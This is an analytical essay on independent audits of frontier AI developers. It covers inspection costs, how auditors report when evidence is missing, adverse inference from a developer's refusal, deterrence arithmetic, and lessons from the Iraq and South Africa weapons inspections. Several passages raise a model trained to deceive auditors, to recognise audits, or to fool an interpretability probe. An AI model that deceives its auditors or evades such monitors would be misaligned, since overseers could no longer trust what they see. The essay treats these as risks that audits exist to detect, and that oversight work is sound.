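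Cost is a more serious problem, especially if inspectors are present permanently. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying thirty inspectors $500,000 each would cost $15 million a year. Placing thirty at each of the six companies that accepted the White House accord's deadlines would cost $90 million a year, about as much as the OPCW's annual budget of €83 million. The companies could easily afford that, and a permanent team could be much smaller than thirty if the record were good.

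Developers should pay for inspections in advance, through a common fund that keeps enough in reserve for several inspections. If an AI inspectorate billed developers individually, a company under suspicion could delay an inspection by paying late. The OPCW is vulnerable in the same way. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that, according to its new head, the OPCW is missing a quarter of its budget, largely because the United States has not paid its share.

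## From incomplete evidence to a finding

An auditor usually has to write its conclusion without having seen everything it asked for. The developer may have refused to show the last stages of training, or had some of the evidence redacted (OpenAI, for example, may ask Apollo to make redactions). Some records may no longer exist. Readers need to know how much the missing material could have changed the conclusion.

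An auditor who never looked can truthfully write, "We found no evidence that the developer trained its model to deceive auditors." "We have evidence that the developer did not do this" is a much stronger claim, because it means the auditor looked where signs of such training would probably have appeared and found none.

The auditor should report how rare a violation would have to be for the search to be likely to miss it. Checking a random sample of 57 out of 1,000 training environments would very probably expose a problem that affected 50 of them, but would have only an 11% chance of exposing one that affected two. The auditor should also report whether the developer could have prepared for the search, because a clean result is much weaker evidence if it did.

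Findings about AI systems also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues recommend that each finding list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one stops being true. A finding about a model's behaviour might lapse when the developer changes the weights or the system prompt.

### What financial auditors write when records are missing

Financial auditors have standard ways to report on incomplete evidence. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report* sets out three options for an auditor who can't fully approve a company's accounts. The auditor can approve the accounts except for a named matter (a qualified opinion), state that they don't give a fair picture (an adverse opinion), or decline to give an opinion (a disclaimer).

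The choice depends partly on whether the problem is "pervasive", which roughly means that it affects many parts of the accounts or a large share of them.

| | Serious but confined | Serious and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found that the accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer |

If managers withhold something important, the auditor must first ask them to release it. If they refuse, the auditor normally tells the board and looks for another way to get the evidence. If the auditor gets enough evidence another way, the refusal doesn't affect the opinion. Otherwise, the auditor qualifies the opinion or, when the possible effects are pervasive, withdraws from the audit or disclaims an opinion. The refusal may also lead the auditor to reassess the risk of fraud.

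The American rules are a bit stricter. Under *AS 3105* (2017), from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, an auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when the client itself has significantly limited the audit. A qualified opinion must use a phrase such as "except for", because "subject to" is too weak. The exception must describe what might be wrong with the accounts, not just what the auditor couldn't do.

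An AI auditor could follow the same rules. If the developer withholds a version of the model that serves a single customer, the auditor could approve the developer's safety claims except as they apply to that version. But if the developer claims that nobody trained the model to recognise audits and withholds the final training data, the missing data could undermine almost everything the auditor observed. The auditor should disclaim any opinion on that claim.

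A narrow audit can still end in an opinion rather than a disclaimer. The PCAOB lets an auditor report on a company's balance sheet alone if the auditor has full access to the information behind it. Similarly, an AI auditor could give a clean opinion on one claim if it could do all the work needed to check that claim. But the report's title and first sentence should name the claim, so that readers don't mistake the opinion for a verdict on the company.

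Financial auditors who disclaim an opinion are not allowed to list the tests they performed or approve individual items in the accounts, since this could overshadow the disclaimer. The ban on listing tests is probably too strict for AI audits. Readers of a financial audit know roughly what auditors do, but AI audits have no standard procedure, so their readers need a description of the tests. The disclaimer should still come first, and the audit contract should prohibit the developer from quoting favourable results without it.

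### Treating a refusal as evidence

A disclaimer is much better for a guilty developer than an adverse opinion. If refusing access had no other consequence, every developer with something to hide would refuse. Adverse inference is meant to prevent this by treating an unjustified refusal as evidence against the developer. Similarly, when one side in a court case deliberately destroys evidence, courts sometimes let the jury assume that the evidence would have hurt that side.

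The strength of the inference depends on how often innocent developers refuse. Suppose 10% of developers have trained a model to deceive auditors, and 80% of those refuse to show their final training data. If 20% of innocent developers also refuse, to protect trade secrets, the probability that a developer who refuses is guilty is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 31%.

If 60% of innocent developers refuse, a refusal raises the probability of guilt to only 13%, barely above the auditor's initial estimate. Refusals to show training data are probably closer to this case at the moment, because the data is so valuable.

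An auditor can make a refusal more informative by offering alternatives that protect the developer's secrets, such as letting one person read a random sample in a secure room. Suppose 10% of developers are guilty, and 60% of guilty developers but only 5% of innocent ones turn down every alternative. A developer that turns them all down then has a 57% chance of being guilty. That would justify a deeper investigation, but it isn't a finding of guilt, and it doesn't reveal what the developer is hiding.

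### What the inspectors said about Iraq in 2003

Governments drew an adverse inference about Iraq before the 2003 war, and they were wrong. Iraq had deceived inspectors for years after 1991. No UN inspectors were in the country from the end of 1998 until November 2002, when they returned under Hans Blix of UNMOVIC and Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA. In December, Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages, most of it reprinted from earlier documents.

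Blix (2003), in *An Update on Inspection*, described several gaps to the UN Security Council on 27 January:

- Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 chemical bombs in its war with Iran, but an Iraqi air force document recorded only 13,000. The other 6,500 would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent.
- Iraq said it had made about 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed it in 1991, but had no convincing evidence of the destruction.
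- Iraq had resubmitted an old document without a table listing 650 kilograms of imported growth medium, and somebody had renumbered the pages. That was enough medium for about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax.

Blix told the council that "presumptions do not solve the problem". He did not treat these gaps as proof of hidden weapons, and he also refused to grant the presumption of innocence that Iraqi officials wanted.

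By mid-February UNMOVIC had made more than 400 inspections at more than 300 sites, all without notice. It had found a small number of empty chemical munitions but no weapons of mass destruction. In *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, Blix (2003) warned against jumping to the conclusion that the missing 1,000 tonnes existed, though he didn't exclude the possibility. The same day, the White House (2003) cited the unaccounted-for anthrax and VX as cause for concern that Saddam Hussein had weapons.

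The IAEA could go further because it had better evidence. US intelligence agencies suspected that Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes for uranium-enrichment centrifuges, while Iraq said they were for rockets. According to the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, inspectors tested Iraq's account by obtaining designs, purchase records, committee minutes and samples, and by interviewing the staff. This evidence showed that Iraq had copied the tubes' dimensions from rockets imported before 1987 and had changed the required precision several times as the project struggled. The inspectors concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them in centrifuges.

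This was evidence that an innocent explanation was true, which is better than failing to find evidence of a guilty one. On 7 March ElBaradei reported no "evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Blix had no comparable records of what had happened to the chemical and biological weapons. The same day, in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (2003), he estimated that resolving the main remaining questions would take months, but the war began less than two weeks later.

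### What the search after the war found

The Iraq Survey Group, set up by the US government, searched Iraq for weapons of mass destruction from May 2003 to September 2004. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, by a panel that investigated the intelligence failure for the US president, summarises the results. The group found no evidence that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear weapons programme after 1991, no stockpiles of biological agents and no substantial stocks of chemical weapons. In October 2002, US agencies had estimated that Iraq probably had up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. The agencies were right about little except that Iraq had missiles exceeding the permitted range.

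Iraq still had some chemical weapons. Britain's Iraq Inquiry reports that the survey group expected small numbers of degraded weapons from before 1991 to keep turning up, but did not consider them a significant military threat. An inspector who had declared in 2003 that Iraq had none would therefore have been slightly wrong. To avoid the same error, an AI auditor should specify how large a violation its finding rules out.

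The WMD Commission considered the analysts' suspicion of Iraq reasonable, given Iraq's past deception. But they went wrong when the suspicion "hardened into a presumption". They began to demand proof that Iraq had no weapons, and some took contrary evidence as a sign of successful concealment. For example, the aluminium tubes had the same dimensions and material as tubes for rockets that Iraq had declared in 1996, but analysts dismissed the rocket explanation as a cover story.

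A weapons inspection is pointless if inspectors treat finding a weapon as proof of guilt and finding nothing as proof of concealment. An AI auditor would make the same mistake if it took an alarm from a probe as proof of a hidden aim, and no alarm as proof that the developer had trained the model to fool the probe. Before each test, the auditor should therefore write down which result would make it less suspicious, and choose a different test if no result would.

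Analysts also relied too heavily on one informant. Almost all the US information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants came from a man codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. The commission found that CIA analysts gave his stories too much weight because the stories fitted what they already believed. It also noted that daily intelligence reports can seem to confirm each other when they all come from one source. An auditor who hears the same rumour from five employees should find out whether they all heard it from the same colleague.

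### Why Iraq looked guilty

Iraq couldn't prove that it had destroyed its weapons, because in 1991 it had secretly destroyed many of them along with the supporting records. According to the WMD Commission, only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew about some of these decisions. Many officials who dealt with the inspectors may therefore not have known the truth.

Iraq was also breaking other rules, which made it look as if it had more to hide. It had imported 380 rocket engines in violation of sanctions, and its Al Samoud 2 missile had flown 183 kilometres in a test, when the limit was 150.

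Iraq also doubted that honesty would help. According to UNMOVIC, Iraqi officials often complained that inspectors would always want more and that the inspections were a way to prolong economic sanctions indefinitely. Many historians think Saddam also wanted to keep Iran unsure whether he still had chemical and biological weapons, even while he tried to convince the inspectors that he had none.

Iraq became more helpful in early 2003, but it was hard to make up for the lost records. It gave inspectors the names of 83 people who had taken part in destroying the chemical weapons. It also dug up a disposal site and recovered eight complete bombs. Blix pointed out that even an exact count of the bombs destroyed there would not settle the matter, because inspectors also needed to know how many Iraq had made. An AI developer would have the same difficulty proving that it had deleted every copy of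 a dangerous model.

### Why inspectors believed South Africa

In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk disclosed that South Africa had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. Like Iraq, it had disarmed without international inspectors watching. But it then opened its records to the IAEA and let inspectors visit repeatedly, so they could check the government's account against documents and nuclear material. Blix credits South Africa's success to two years of "wholehearted cooperation". Inspectors accepted its declarations, as they later accepted Libya's.

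Some circumstances made South Africa's disarmament easier to verify. It had chosen to disarm and wanted the world to know, and inspectors hadn't spent years catching it in lies. Its bombs also needed highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can measure and compare with production records. An AI developer may want to keep most of its work secret, and measuring physical material won't show auditors whether it has kept a copy of a model.

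### How a truthful AI developer could be believed

A truthful developer can't prove that it has never trained an undeclared model, just as Iraq couldn't prove that it had no anthrax. UNMOVIC calls proving the negative "a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections". But the developer can make its account much easier to check:

- It can preserve old models and records, and delete them only after the auditor has examined them. If Iraq had invited inspectors to watch it destroy its weapons in 1991, much of the later dispute would have been unnecessary.
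- It can report its own failures before the auditor finds them, which Iraq rarely did.
- It can let staff talk to the auditor without a company representative or a recording. By 7 March 2003, UNMOVIC had asked 38 Iraqis for private interviews, and only ten had accepted its terms.
- It can agree with the auditor on a list of open questions and on what would settle each one. UNMOVIC drew up such a list for Iraq in 2003. UN News' *UN to release list of remaining tasks for complete Iraqi disarmament* describes 29 groups of issues, each ending with what Iraq could do to resolve it.

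The list protects both sides because the developer knows what it has to do and the auditor can point to specific unanswered questions. But the auditor must be able to add questions when new evidence appears.

A deceptive developer could imitate some of this behaviour, so the auditor should give most weight to evidence that is hard to fake. The records on Iraq's aluminium tubes were convincing partly because they covered more than a decade and included failures and changes of plan. Forging such a history used to take a lot of work, but a developer could now have a language model write thousands of consistent memos in an afternoon, so old records are much more convincing if the developer gave the auditor their hashes when they were written.

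If the developer has already lost its early records, the auditor should disclaim any opinion on that period. The auditor can still make a full inventory now and monitor what happens from then on, which would stop the gap in the records from growing.

### When cheating stops paying

An audit can also deter cheating, even if it would miss many violations. Suppose a developer gains G if it hides a violation successfully and loses F if the auditor catches it. If p is the probability of getting caught, the developer's expected gain from cheating is

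(1 − p)G − pF.

This is negative when

p > G / (G + F).

If the gain is $50 million and the loss is $200 million, the threshold is 50/250, or 20%. An auditor who would catch only one violation in four (25%) could therefore still make cheating unprofitable on average.

The threshold changes considerably with the assumptions. For example, an innocent developer may also incur F if falsely accused, which makes honesty less attractive. If this happens with probability q, cheating is no longer worthwhile when p > (G + qF) / (G + F).

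| Case | Gain | Loss if caught | Detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | $50 million | $200 million | 20% |
| Developer pays the penalty but keeps the gain | $50 million | $200 million | 25% |
| Auditor falsely accuses 5% of honest developers | $50 million | $200 million | 24% |
| Auditor falsely accuses 20% of honest developers | $50 million | $200 million | 36% |
| Weak penalty | $50 million | $15 million | 77% |
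| Very large gain | $5 billion | $200 million | 96% |

If auditors accuse honest and dishonest developers equally often, no penalty, however large, will deter cheating. Iraq's complaint about sanctions illustrates the problem, because a government that expects punishment either way has little reason to cooperate. Using adverse inference too aggressively could have the same effect on AI developers.

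When detection is weak, deterrence can also require very large penalties. If an auditor makes twelve random visits a year, the chance that at least one falls during two days of secret fine-tuning is about 6%. If the developer stands to gain $50 million and such a visit is its only risk, the penalty would have to exceed about $780 million to deter it. Better records would probably be cheaper.

The calculation assumes that the developer knows the odds and cares about the company's expected profit. In practice, the decision may be made by a few managers who expect to leave before anyone finds out, or who think they are too clever to get caught. Volkswagen's managers cheated despite the risk of penalties, which eventually reached billions of dollars. Personal liability might deter such people better than a larger fine for the company.

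A fine is also inadequate when a violation could cause a catastrophe. The company might not have enough money to compensate everyone harmed, and no payment would bring back the dead. Auditors therefore need to find the violation early enough to stop it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that detecting a banned training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". It recommends agreeing in advance on what counts as a serious breach and on responses that escalate, for example from closer inspection to loss of market access.

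Somebody must also decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each government chose its number by making a political judgement about how much uncertainty it could tolerate. Seismologists could only estimate how often they might mistake an explosion for an earthquake. An AI auditor can likewise estimate the chance that it missed something, but the public and its representatives should decide whether that chance is low enough.
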